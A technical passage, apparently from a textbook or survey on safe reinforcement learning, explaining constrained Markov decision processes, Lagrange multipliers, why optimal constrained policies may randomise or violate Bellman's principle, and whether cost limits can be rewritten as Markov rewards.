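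The agent did not need to fall to earn that much. When Wan and colleagues raised the cost of a restart from 1 to 100, the number of restarts under SAC dropped from 215 to 2, while the reward per step, excluding the cost, barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61. A higher cost also reduced falls on Humanoid with the other three algorithms, but reward rose for TD3 and dropped for PPO from 7.66 to 6.28. The effect of a given cost on falls and reward thus depended on the algorithm. Wan and colleagues treat the cost as a setting to tune and leave open how to choose it.

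## Constrained Markov decision processes: how a limit changes the optimal policy

Wan and colleagues had to choose a penalty for each restart, and the same penalty led to different numbers of falls under different algorithms. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead states how many falls are acceptable, and solving the problem determines the right weight on falls. The limit also changes the optimal policy, which may have to choose between actions at random. Partway through a run, it may also prescribe an action that nobody would choose if they were planning afresh from that point.

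### The discounted and the long-run form

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs c(s, a) to an ordinary MDP, each with its own limit b. In the discounted form, the first state comes from a start distribution μ, and the problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(Sₜ, Aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(Sₜ, Aₜ)] ≤ b

with one inequality for each cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the most popular formulations in the field. Their version has episodes of fixed length and lets the cost have a different discount factor from the reward. In the long-run form, both quantities are averages per step:

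maximise limₙ→∞ (1/n) E[Σₜ r(Sₜ, Aₜ)] subject to limₙ→∞ (1/n) E[Σₜ c(Sₜ, Aₜ)] ≤ b

where the sums run over the first n steps.

A limit on discounted cost gives little weight to costs that come late. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs no cost for 1,000 steps and then a cost of 1 on every step for ever has a total discounted cost of only 0.004. Its long-run average cost is 1, so any average limit below 1 would rule it out. But a single loss of finite size, such as the one-off damage of 1,000 in the earlier example, adds nothing to the long-run average, so an average limit doesn't prevent it. Both kinds of limit apply to expected cost, averaged over all possible runs, so low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones.

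### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Searching directly among policies is awkward, because a change in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. It is easier to work with the policy's occupancy measure x(s, a), the share of time it spends in state s taking action a. In the long-run form this is an ordinary share of steps. In the discounted form, early steps count for more:

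x(s, a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

A policy's long-run reward is then Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), and its long-run cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a). In the discounted form, the same sums equal the discounted totals multiplied by 1−γ. Reward and cost are therefore both linear in the shares x(s, a).

Not every table of shares is possible. The agent must enter each state as often as it leaves, as in the earlier calculation of the stationary distribution. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) writes out the resulting program for the average reward. With a limit added, it is:

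maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) over all tables x, subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) p(s′|s, a) for every state s′

Σ x(s, a) = 1 and x(s, a) ≥ 0

Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. For the discounted form, the right-hand side of the balance equation becomes (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) p(s′|s, a), and the limit becomes (1−γ)b. The solution gives the policy directly:

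π(a|s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

If the denominator is zero, the agent never spends time in that state in the long run, and any action will do there.

Suppose that high fans wear out the bearings in the data centre, and the operator limits them to 5% of all minutes. The cost is 1 for every minute on high fans, and b is 0.05. The program has four unknown shares, with this solution:

| State and action | Share of all minutes | Reward | Cost |
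|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, low fans | 0.867 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal, high fans | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Hot, low fans | 0.083 | −2 | 0 |
| Hot, high fans | 0.050 | −2.25 | 1 |

The system is hot 13.3% of the time, so the optimal policy runs the fans high in 37.5% of hot minutes (0.05 / 0.133), chosen at random. Its average reward is 0.5875, halfway between the 0.5 of always running the fans low and the 0.675 of the best policy without a limit.

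A limit can also be slack or impossible to meet. A 10% limit on the share of hot minutes changes nothing, because the best policy without a limit already produces exactly that share. No policy can meet a 9% limit, because one normal minute in ten turns hot whatever the fans do.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a short argument that, in a discounted constrained MDP, policies that remember the past can do no better than memoryless policies, which look only at the current state. Applying the formula for π above to any policy's occupancy measure gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. Reward and costs depend only on the occupancy measure, so the two policies are equally good. For the long-run form, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states that if the MDP is unichain, the linear program finds the best average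 reward among all policies, including those with memory.

### The price of a limit

A smaller example shows how a limit reduces reward. An agent has one state and two actions. "Fast" earns 10 at a cost of 1, "slow" earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the average cost may not exceed 0.1. If the agent goes fast on a share x of its steps, its average reward is 4 + 6x and its average cost is x. The best policy is therefore to go fast 10% of the time, for an average reward of 4.6, compared with 10 without the limit.

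For any limit b between 0 and 1, the best reward is 4 + 6b, so tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.09 lowers the best reward from 4.6 to 4.54. The slope of 6 is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the reward the agent loses for each unit the limit is tightened. For this reason, the multiplier is usually interpreted as a price, as Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) mention in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. Above b = 1, the limit no longer restricts the agent, so the multiplier is zero.

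The multiplier can also serve as a charge. The Lagrangian of a policy is its reward minus λ times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit:

L(π, λ) = g_r(π) − λ (g_c(π) − b)

where g_r and g_c are the average reward and the average cost. A policy that stays below the limit receives a credit for the unused part.

| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ = 6 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
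| Fast 10% of the time | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Always fast | 10 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

For any λ, a policy that keeps to the limit scores at least its own reward, because no penalty is subtracted. The highest score in each column is therefore at least as large as the best reward the limit allows. The smallest of these upper bounds is 4.6, at λ = 6, which is exactly the constrained optimum. This equality is an instance of strong duality, and it allows an algorithm to search for λ instead of handling the limit directly. At λ = 6 all three policies score the same, so rewarding the agent with its original reward minus 6 times the cost would not by itself make it choose the 10% mix.

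In the data centre, the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on high fans is 1.75, so allowing them in 6% of minutes instead of 5% would raise the average reward by 0.0175. The multiplier equals the advantage of high fans in a hot minute over a policy that always runs them low. Subtracting 1.75 from the reward for each minute on high fans makes the two settings equally good in a hot minute, which is why randomising between them is optimal.

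Chong and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal if it stays within the cost limit, the Lagrange multiplier is not negative, the multiplier is zero unless the policy's cost equals the limit, and the policy chooses only actions with the highest score in every state it reaches. An action's score is its reward, minus the multiplier times its cost, plus the expected bias of the next state. If the policy randomises between actions in a state, those actions therefore have equal scores.

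We can bound the multiplier λ without solving the problem if we know a policy that stays strictly below the limit. Suppose this policy leaves an amount m of the limit unused and earns g′, and the constrained optimum is g*. With the correct λ, no policy scores more than g*, so g′ + λm ≤ g*, and λ is at most (g* − g′)/m. Always going slow leaves 0.1 of the limit unused and earns 4, so λ is at most 0.6/0.1 = 6, which is its exact value here. If no policy stays strictly below the limit, λ may be very large and hard to find by trial and error.

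### Why the best policy may randomise

Every ordinary finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but the fast/slow example has none among policies without memory. Its only deterministic policies without memory are "always fast", which breaks the limit, and "always slow", which gives up 0.6 per step.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. The linear program always has a solution at a corner of the set of possible tables. At a corner, the number of non-zero shares is at most the number of independent equations and limits, which is S + K for S states and K limits. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one non-zero share, which leaves at most K for additional actions. The data centre has two states and one limit, and its solution has three non-zero shares. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that unichain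 problems with long-run averages and K limits never require randomising in more than K states. For the discounted form, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) prove in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that K limits require at most K more actions than a deterministic policy would use.

An agent can use memory instead of randomness. If it goes fast on every tenth step, it earns 4.6 at a cost of 0.1. It needs a counter to do this, because the single state does not record how many steps have passed.

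When an agent can settle in more than one place, the linear program's optimum may be unreachable for any memoryless policy. Suppose the two-room robot earns 10 at a cost of 1 for each step it stays in room A, earns 4 at no cost for each step it stays in room B, and earns nothing at no cost when it moves between them. The cost limit is again 0.1. The linear program gives the same answer as before, with 10% of the time in A, 90% in B, no moves and an average reward of 4.6. No memoryless policy can achieve this, since a robot that never moves stays in one room. A robot whose round trips last 1,000 steps on average, two of them spent moving, earns 4.592 per step. Longer round trips bring the average closer to 4.6, but none reaches it.

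For this reason the linear program is an exact restatement of the problem only if the MDP is unichain. Otherwise, the set of attainable tables of shares is missing some of its boundary points. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) showed in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that the missing points do not change the optimal value. In any finite weakly communicating problem where some policy satisfies the limit, the best value that memoryless policies can approach equals the value of the linear program, and strong duality holds. They could not extend the proof to multichain problems, so it remains unclear whether the result holds there.

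The robot can reach 4.6 exactly by choosing at random once, at the start. With probability 0.1 it goes to room A and stays there for ever, and otherwise it stays in B. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that in a communicating MDP with long-run averages, randomising once over a few deterministic policies is always enough. The number of policies needed is at most one more than the number of limits, and smaller if some limits are slack or redundant. The robot's expected cost is 0.1, as required, but one run in ten incurs ten times the permitted cost on every step and the rest incur none.

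### Dependence on the start

In an ordinary MDP, one policy can be best from every state. Szepesvári uses an example with two states, L and R, to show that this can fail under a cost limit. From L the agent can stay, which earns and costs nothing, or move to R, which earns 1 at a cost of 1. In R it can only stay, which earns 1 at a cost of −1, offsetting other costs. The cost limit is 0, and γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

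Let β be the probability of starting in L, and p the probability that the agent stays when it is there. The expected reward is 1 − βp, which is highest when p is as small as possible. The expected cost is β(1−p) − (1−β), which is at or below 0 only if p is at least (2β−1)/β.

| Chance of starting in L | Best probability of staying in L | Expected reward | Best expected reward without randomising |
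|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent in L has the same options and the same future in every row. The rows differ in how likely it was to have started elsewhere, which matters because starts in R create slack in the constraint that moves from L can use up. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses a version of this example and notes that the optimal policy is unique, so no single policy is optimal for two different starting distributions.

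The last column also shows how much forbidding randomisation can reduce the reward. When β is 0.51, the best policy earns 0.98 and the best deterministic policy earns 0.49, the lowest reward any policy could earn.

A limit can change the optimal policy because the best action can no longer be chosen for each state separately. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) attributes this to the state containing no information about the resource. One remedy is to add the remaining resource to the state, which restores an ordinary MDP but makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of resources.

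If the MDP is unichain, each memoryless policy has a long-run average reward and cost that don't depend on the starting state, so the same policy is optimal under a limit from every start. The data centre's operator can therefore use the same 37.5% rule whether the system is normal or hot on the first day. In a communicating MDP, the best average reward is also the same from every start, with or without a limit.

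### The best deterministic policy

Randomising is awkward in practice. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that rolls a die to decide what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability and explanation. McMahan mentions a self-driving car that changes lanes at random (*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, 2024). A designer may therefore want the best policy that never randomises, but finding it is NP-hard, while the best randomised policy is easy to compute.

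Suppose an agent passes through three rooms and can do one job in each. The jobs earn 6, 10 and 12 and use 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, and the agent's expected total energy use is limited to 5. The best policy that may randomise does the first two jobs and the third with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of 24. The best deterministic policy skips the first job, even though it has the highest reward per unit of energy, and does the other two for a reward of 22. Finding the best deterministic policy means comparing combinations of jobs, and the number of combinations doubles with every extra room. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The randomised policy uses 5 units on average but 6 in two-thirds of runs.

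Deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies even two limits is NP-hard. Szepesvári's proof starts from another NP-hard problem, finding a round trip through a road network that visits every town exactly once. Let the towns be the states and the roads the actions, let the agent start in its home town and earn 1 whenever it leaves it, and set γ to 1/2. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵐ), and one that never returns has a return of 1. With ten towns, one limit requires the return to be at least 1/(1 − 2⁻¹⁰) and the other requires it to be at most that. Only a policy that comes home every ten steps meets both. It must visit all ten towns, because a deterministic policy that reached any other town twice before getting home would repeat the same loop forever. A method that quickly decided whether such a policy exists would therefore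 also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

A randomised policy can reach the same number by mixing routes, so the problem for such policies can again be solved as a linear program. This advantage disappears if the limits have different discount factors. According to Szepesvári, Feinberg proved in 2000 that checking whether randomised policies can meet the limits is then NP-hard.

Finding the best deterministic policy under a single limit is NP-hard, but McMahan gave an algorithm that finds a deterministic policy that keeps to the limit and comes as close to the best reward as desired. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy, which settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. Instead of maximising reward under a limit on cost, the method minimises cost subject to earning at least a given reward. The agent keeps track of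 a demand v, the expected reward it still has to earn. At each step it chooses an action and assigns a new demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least v. Rounding the demands keeps their number manageable, and loses a little reward without breaking the limit. The approach does not generally extend to several limits, because finding any deterministic policy that meets them all is then NP-hard.

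### Haviv's objection

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal policy is still optimal from whatever state the agent reaches after the first step. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy of a constrained MDP can violate this principle.

In the example, as Chong and colleagues restate it, the system has a 0.5 probability of entering region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a leads to region 2, where the system earns $10 per step and spends 5% of its time in bad states. Action b leads to region 3, where it earns $20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The system never leaves the region it enters. The expected share of time in bad states can be at most 12.5%.

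From the start, action a gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, which just meets the limit, and action b gives 15%, which breaks it. The optimal policy therefore chooses a. But an agent that starts in y would choose b, since 10% is well within the limit and the reward is twice as high. An agent that arrives in y from the start has to give up $10 per step forever because of the risk of entering region 1, even though that risk has passed.

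Haviv's agent is too cautious, but the same mechanism can also make an agent reckless. Chong and colleagues describe a person who wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30% and has a small chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the careful option leaves the person broke 20% of the time. The unused 10 points loosen the limit that applies after a win, and the rarer a win is, the more they loosen it. With a 1% chance of winning, that limit is 1,020%, so the optimal policy allows a winner to squander everything.

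*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the most troubling version. A rover has to cross a cave through tunnel A, which has the higher reward, or tunnel B, which has no rocks. There is a 50% chance that A is rocky, and crossing rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage. The limit on expected damage is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time. The expected damage in A is 8 if the reading is "rocky" and 2 if it is "clear". Always taking A has an expected damage of 5, which exactly meets the limit, so it is the optimal policy. Half of all rovers will therefore get a "rocky" reading and enter A anyway, and four in five of those will hit rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and point out that it follows from the problem statement, not from a faulty algorithm.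 Restricting the rover to deterministic policies does not prevent it, since "always A" is deterministic.

Replanning after each observation does not straightforwardly help either. In a simplified version of the cave, the plan that starts towards A scores 12 and the alternative scores 10. But if the rover starts on the first plan and replans on the way, it switches tunnels after a bad reading and scores less than 10. The first plan is better only if the rover carries out the part that breaks the limit.

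The force of the objection depends on what the limit is for. Suppose an operator has 1,000 rovers and can afford to repair 500 of them. The policy "always A" is then sensible, and the 400 wrecks among rovers that saw a warning are part of the plan. If the limit is instead meant to protect each rover, or people near it, the same policy is absurd. Similarly, in Haviv's example, if a regulator limits the combined bad time of 1,000 systems, the systems in y do have to compensate for those in region 1.

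The objection also does not apply to some problems. The data centre is unichain, so a policy's average cost is the same from every starting state, and the optimal policy remains optimal and within the limit from any state the system reaches. Haviv's example depends on separate regions that the system cannot leave, and the rover example depends on a cost that adds up over a finite trip.

### Replies to the objection

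Chong and colleagues first defend the principle by reinterpreting it, so that the policy need only be optimal at y for a problem with a different limit. Region 1 contributes 0.5 × 20% = 10 of the 12.5 points, which leaves 2.5 points for y. Since the system reaches y only half the time, the limit there is 5%, and only action a meets it. In general, the optimal policy stays optimal at every state it can reach if one adjusts the limit for what happens elsewhere. This is correct, but Chong and colleagues doubted that it would satisfy Haviv, because one can argue, as in the lottery example, that a limit should not change with past events.

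Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold in every run, except for a set of runs with probability zero, rather than on average over runs. A lottery winner then cannot squander everything, because that run would break the limit. A policy that satisfies such a limit also satisfies it from every state it can reach. However, the proposal fails on the example that prompted it, because half of all runs enter region 1 and have 20% bad time whatever the agent does, so no policy is acceptable.

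Chong and colleagues concluded that limits should apply only to things the agent can control. A designer would place separate limits on regions 2 and 3 and none on region 1. Action b is then optimal both from the start and from y. This fits the intuition, but it requires the designer to know in advance which outcomes depend on the agent's decisions. It also removes the limit on the total share of bad time, which is now 15% in expectation.

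Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe make the same trade in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023). They argue that safety guarantees shouldn't depend on past outcomes, so they reject limits that shift with those outcomes and give each state its own Lagrange multiplier. In Haviv's example, their algorithm chooses b, which is consistent from both states but, by their own calculation, breaks the limit of 0.125 at the starting state.

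Ho and colleagues instead kept the original limit but applied it again at every step. After every possible history, the cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the limit of 5. A rover that reads "rocky" must take tunnel B, because its expected cost in tunnel A is 8, while one that reads "clear" may take A. The expected damage over all rovers falls from 5 to 1. Some rovers still hit rocks after a wrong "clear" reading, so the rule doesn't guarantee that every run stays within the limit. Such a guarantee would rule out tunnel A altogether.

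This version restores Bellman's principle and removes the need to randomise. If an acceptable policy tosses a coin at some point, the histories that follow each outcome must keep to the limit on their own, so the agent can take the outcome with the higher expected reward. The fast/slow agent had to randomise because its slow steps could offset its fast ones. In tests on benchmark problems, policies under the repeated limit earned rewards competitive with those under the ordinary limit, without the self-destructive behaviour.

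*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) is the most recent reply. It requires that, after every history the agent might encounter, the expected discounted cost from then on be below a limit that depends on the current state. Low past costs do not loosen this limit, whereas under Ho and colleagues' rule the agent can still use any unused budget.

An optimal policy may need memory when a limit on future cost applies in every state, though it needs none when a discounted limit applies only at the start. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in the first starting state and 1 in the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the reward, because an agent that came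 from the first state would then break its limit. A policy that remembers the starting state can take the reward whenever the agent started in the second state, for an expected return of γ/2.

Gan and Mandal also proved that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, while one with memory can be computed in polynomial time. For each state, their algorithm calculates all combinations of future reward and future cost that an acceptable policy could achieve from there. The agent starts with the best combination as its target. On each step it chooses an action, possibly at random, and a new target for the next state. These choices keep the expected immediate reward and cost, plus γ times the expected new target, equal to the old target. The agent only has to remember its current target, which is two numbers, instead of the entire history. The resulting policy comes within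 any chosen ε of the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen δ.

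## Whether a limit can be rewritten as a reward

A constrained MDP keeps reward and cost apart, which would be unnecessary if some single reward led to the same behaviour. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, implies that such a reward exists. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, reads this either as advice to concentrate research on problems with a single objective or as a claim that one reward suffices for whatever an agent should do, and limits are a good test of that claim.

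### A penalty of exactly the right size

The obvious way to combine the reward and the cost is to subtract a fixed multiple w of the cost from the reward. In the fast/slow example, with its 10% limit on fast steps, the agent then always goes fast if w is below 6 and always goes slow if w is above 6. At exactly 6, the correct Lagrange multiplier, every mixture of fast and slow scores the same, so the reward doesn't favour the 10% policy. The correct multiplier is also 6 for a limit of 20% or 90%, so the penalised reward is the same whichever of these limits the designer chose.

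Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one. The penalised problem is an ordinary finite MDP, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. If solving it always solved the constrained problem, the constrained problem would always have a deterministic solution too, but the fast/slow example has none.

He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal mixture ensures that the opponent can't gain by changing tactics. The 10% policy has the same property, because its Lagrangian score was 4.6 whatever the value of λ, whereas the score of "always slow" drops if λ falls and that of "always fast" drops if λ rises. To find the constrained optimum, an algorithm has to look for a policy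 whose score holds up when the multiplier changes, and it can't check this if the penalty is fixed.

### Limits of zero

There is an important case in which a fixed penalty does work. Suppose that the cost is never negative, the limit is zero, and at least one policy meets it, as when a robot must never enter a certain room and is able to avoid it. Let g* be the best reward that a cost-free policy can earn, and let λ* be an optimal Lagrange multiplier. (In a discounted or unichain problem, the linear program guarantees that a finite one exists.) By strong duality, no policy π scores more than g* at this weight:

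g_r(π) − λ* g_c(π) ≤ g*

Now choose any larger weight w. Subtracting the extra penalty from both sides gives

g_r(π) − w g_c(π) ≤ g* − (w − λ*) g_c(π)

Any policy with a positive cost therefore scores less than g*, while the best zero-cost policy scores exactly g*. So every policy that maximises the penalised reward has zero cost and earns g*, as the designer wanted. In the fast/slow example with a limit of zero, any weight above 6 makes the agent always go slow, which is correct for that limit.

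When the limit b is above zero, the last term becomes (w − λ*)(g_c(π) − b), which is negative for a policy whose cost is below b. The bound therefore no longer rules out such a policy having the highest penalised reward, because the penalty applies even to cost that the limit allows.

Even for a limit of zero, the designer has to know roughly how large λ* is. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra 1 per step and has a one-in-a-million chance per step of causing an accident with a cost of 1. The weight must then exceed a million. Discounting can raise it further. In the earlier example, where γ = 0.99 and the damage comes 2,000 steps after the action that causes it, the extra 0.01 per step has a discounted total of 1, so the weight must exceed 500 million if the damage has a cost of 1 when it happens. A limit of zero on the discounted cost rules out the damage without this calculation.

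For limits above zero, a designer could penalise the agent only for the amount by which it exceeds the limit. If x is the share of fast steps, the score becomes 4 + 6x − w · max(0, x − 0.1), which is highest at x = 0.1 for any w above 6. However, this penalty is not a reward in the MDP sense, because it depends on the agent's average over its whole life, and a single step is not enough to determine whether that average is above 0.1.

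### Fixed penalties in the training of neural networks

The trade-off in the fast/slow example is a straight line because the agent can mix its two actions in any proportion. Neural networks make it harder to replace a limit with a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default whenever a deep learning model has to meet a non-negotiable requirement, such as a safety level or a memory budget. Their argument covers neural networks in general, not only those that learn from reward. They recommend keeping the limit and adapting its weight during training.

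They accept that a fixed penalty is sound if the objective and the constraint are both convex functions of the model's parameters, which roughly means that their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. With the weight set to the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained optimum then also minimises the penalised objective, and if the objective is strictly convex, it is the only minimiser. Choosing an occupancy measure is a linear problem, so it is convex but not strictly convex, which is why the fast/slow example ends in a tie.

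Their example of a failure is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2. The cosine falls as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, which is arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty c, the objective becomes cos x + c sin x. This curve is arch-shaped, so its lowest point is always at one end of the interval. For c below 1 the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1 it is 0, which uses none of the allowance. With ε = 0.6, the correct answer is x ≈ 0.64 and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.75. When c is set to that multiplier, the penalised objective is 1 at x = 0, 0.75 at x = π/2 and 1.25 at the correct answer, which is therefore the worst choice on the interval.

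The same thing happens in reinforcement learning if the policy may not randomise. In the three-room example, the agent could do jobs with rewards of 6, 10 and 12 that use 1, 2 and 3 units of energy, with a limit of 5 units. With a penalty of w per unit, it does every job whose reward per unit of energy is more than w. As w rises, it drops the third job at 4, the second at 5 and the first at 6, so its energy use falls from 6 to 3 to 1 to 0. The best deterministic policy within the limit does the second and third jobs and uses exactly 5 units, but it is not optimal for any w. A policy network can randomise within each state but cannot represent every mixture of policies, so its trade-off between reward and cost may also have points that no penalty reaches. To check for them, a designer would need to know the trade-off around the limit, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that this means solving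 the constrained problem first.

Even where a suitable penalty exists, someone still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most 50% of its connections to be active. They searched for the penalty by repeatedly halving the range of candidate values, and accepted any result within one percentage point of 50%.

| Run | Penalty on active connections | Connections active | Training accuracy |
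|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven training runs, whereas earlier work on the same task needed only one run with an adaptive weight. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because training accuracy was practically the same in all seven runs, and an engineer who only needed to stay under 50% could have stopped after the second. Strictly speaking, the seventh run also breaks the limit.

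In a second experiment, a simple classifier sorted 400 points, split evenly between two classes, and its average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalties from 0 to 100, and the one that came closest to the target produced 75% with an accuracy of 74%. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adaptive weight, and 15 of them ended at 70% with a higher accuracy of 84%. The weight settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring penalties on their grid, and they concede that a finer search might have found a suitable value. The experiment supports the narrower point that many step sizes lead to the same answer, while each penalty leads to a different one.

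Their last objection concerns accountability. Anyone can check a limit, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. If it is trained with a penalty, it may end up producing a few in return for slightly more helpful answers, without anyone having stated that trade.

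Ramirez and colleagues also list objections to their position. A penalty describes the problem better if the designer wants to discourage something but has no threshold in mind. Penalties fit into existing training software and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, as the basic adaptive method does on the cosine example unless something damps the changes in the weight. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data, although penalties don't prevent this either. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that penalties are suited to preferences and constraints to requirements. This division is sensible but mostly concerns practice, and it leaves open whether a cleverer reward than a weighted sum could replace the limit.

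### Two meanings of "express"

Whether a limit can be rewritten as a reward depends on what a reward must do to express a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. One possible test is whether the desired policy maximises the reward. Any deterministic memoryless policy passes, because the designer can assign a reward of 0 to the actions it would choose and −1 to all others. A policy that must randomise cannot be the only optimum of any such reward, for the reason Szepesvári gives.

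Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the desired order. Training on a hard problem rarely finds the optimum, so in practice the reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly too. Under a limit, they rank every policy that keeps to the limit above every policy that breaks it. Among those that keep to it, more reward is better, and among those that break it, less cost is better.

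In the fast/slow example, policies rank higher as the share x of fast steps rises to 10%, and any policy above 10% ranks below all those within the limit. But if a fast step gives a reward of r₁ and a slow one r₂, the policy scores x r₁ + (1 − x) r₂, which is linear in x and so can't peak at 10%. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discounted rewards. If a Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on several other rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces a ranking by a limit, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

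A penalty handled limits of zero well, but it fails the stricter test on them. Suppose the fast/slow agent has a third action, idling, that earns nothing and costs nothing, and that going fast is forbidden altogether. Idling keeps to the limit, so it should rank above a policy that goes slow except for one fast step in a million. For any fixed weight, however, a policy with few enough fast steps scores close to 4, while idling scores 0. Whether this is a fault of the penalty is debatable, since many operators would prefer the rare lapse to a machine that does nothing. For operators who would rather have the idle machine, no finite weight can represent the requirement.

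In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each kind they found goals that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Another is to choose a different action in each state of an environment with two states and two actions. Two policies do this, but any reward that makes both of them optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so choosing the same action in both states is also optimal.

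They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that, for any finite environment with known transition probabilities, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each policy visits each state, then solves a linear program in which the rewards are the unknowns. Abel and colleagues used it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible goals are therefore not rare, although a random set of policies is hardly a typical human goal. The work covers only deterministic policies, so it does not apply to the 10% policy.

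A reward may also fail to carry over from one environment to another. Abel and colleagues showed that a goal can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them. Skalse and Abate give a natural example, the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. In any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them, but no single reward does this for every environment. Making the list also requires knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

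### The conditions under which a reward exists

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) asked which goals can be expressed as a reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold. The discount factor may differ from one transition to the next, and setting it to 1 throughout covers average reward.

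Two of the conditions are that the preferences compare any two lotteries (completeness) and are never circular (transitivity). Under independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however biased the coin. Under continuity, if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some lottery between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. These four conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They already guarantee a kind of reward, the increase in utility from each new step, but this may depend on the whole history. The fifth condition removes that dependence. Adding the same step to the start of two different histories must scale the strength of the preference between them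 by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

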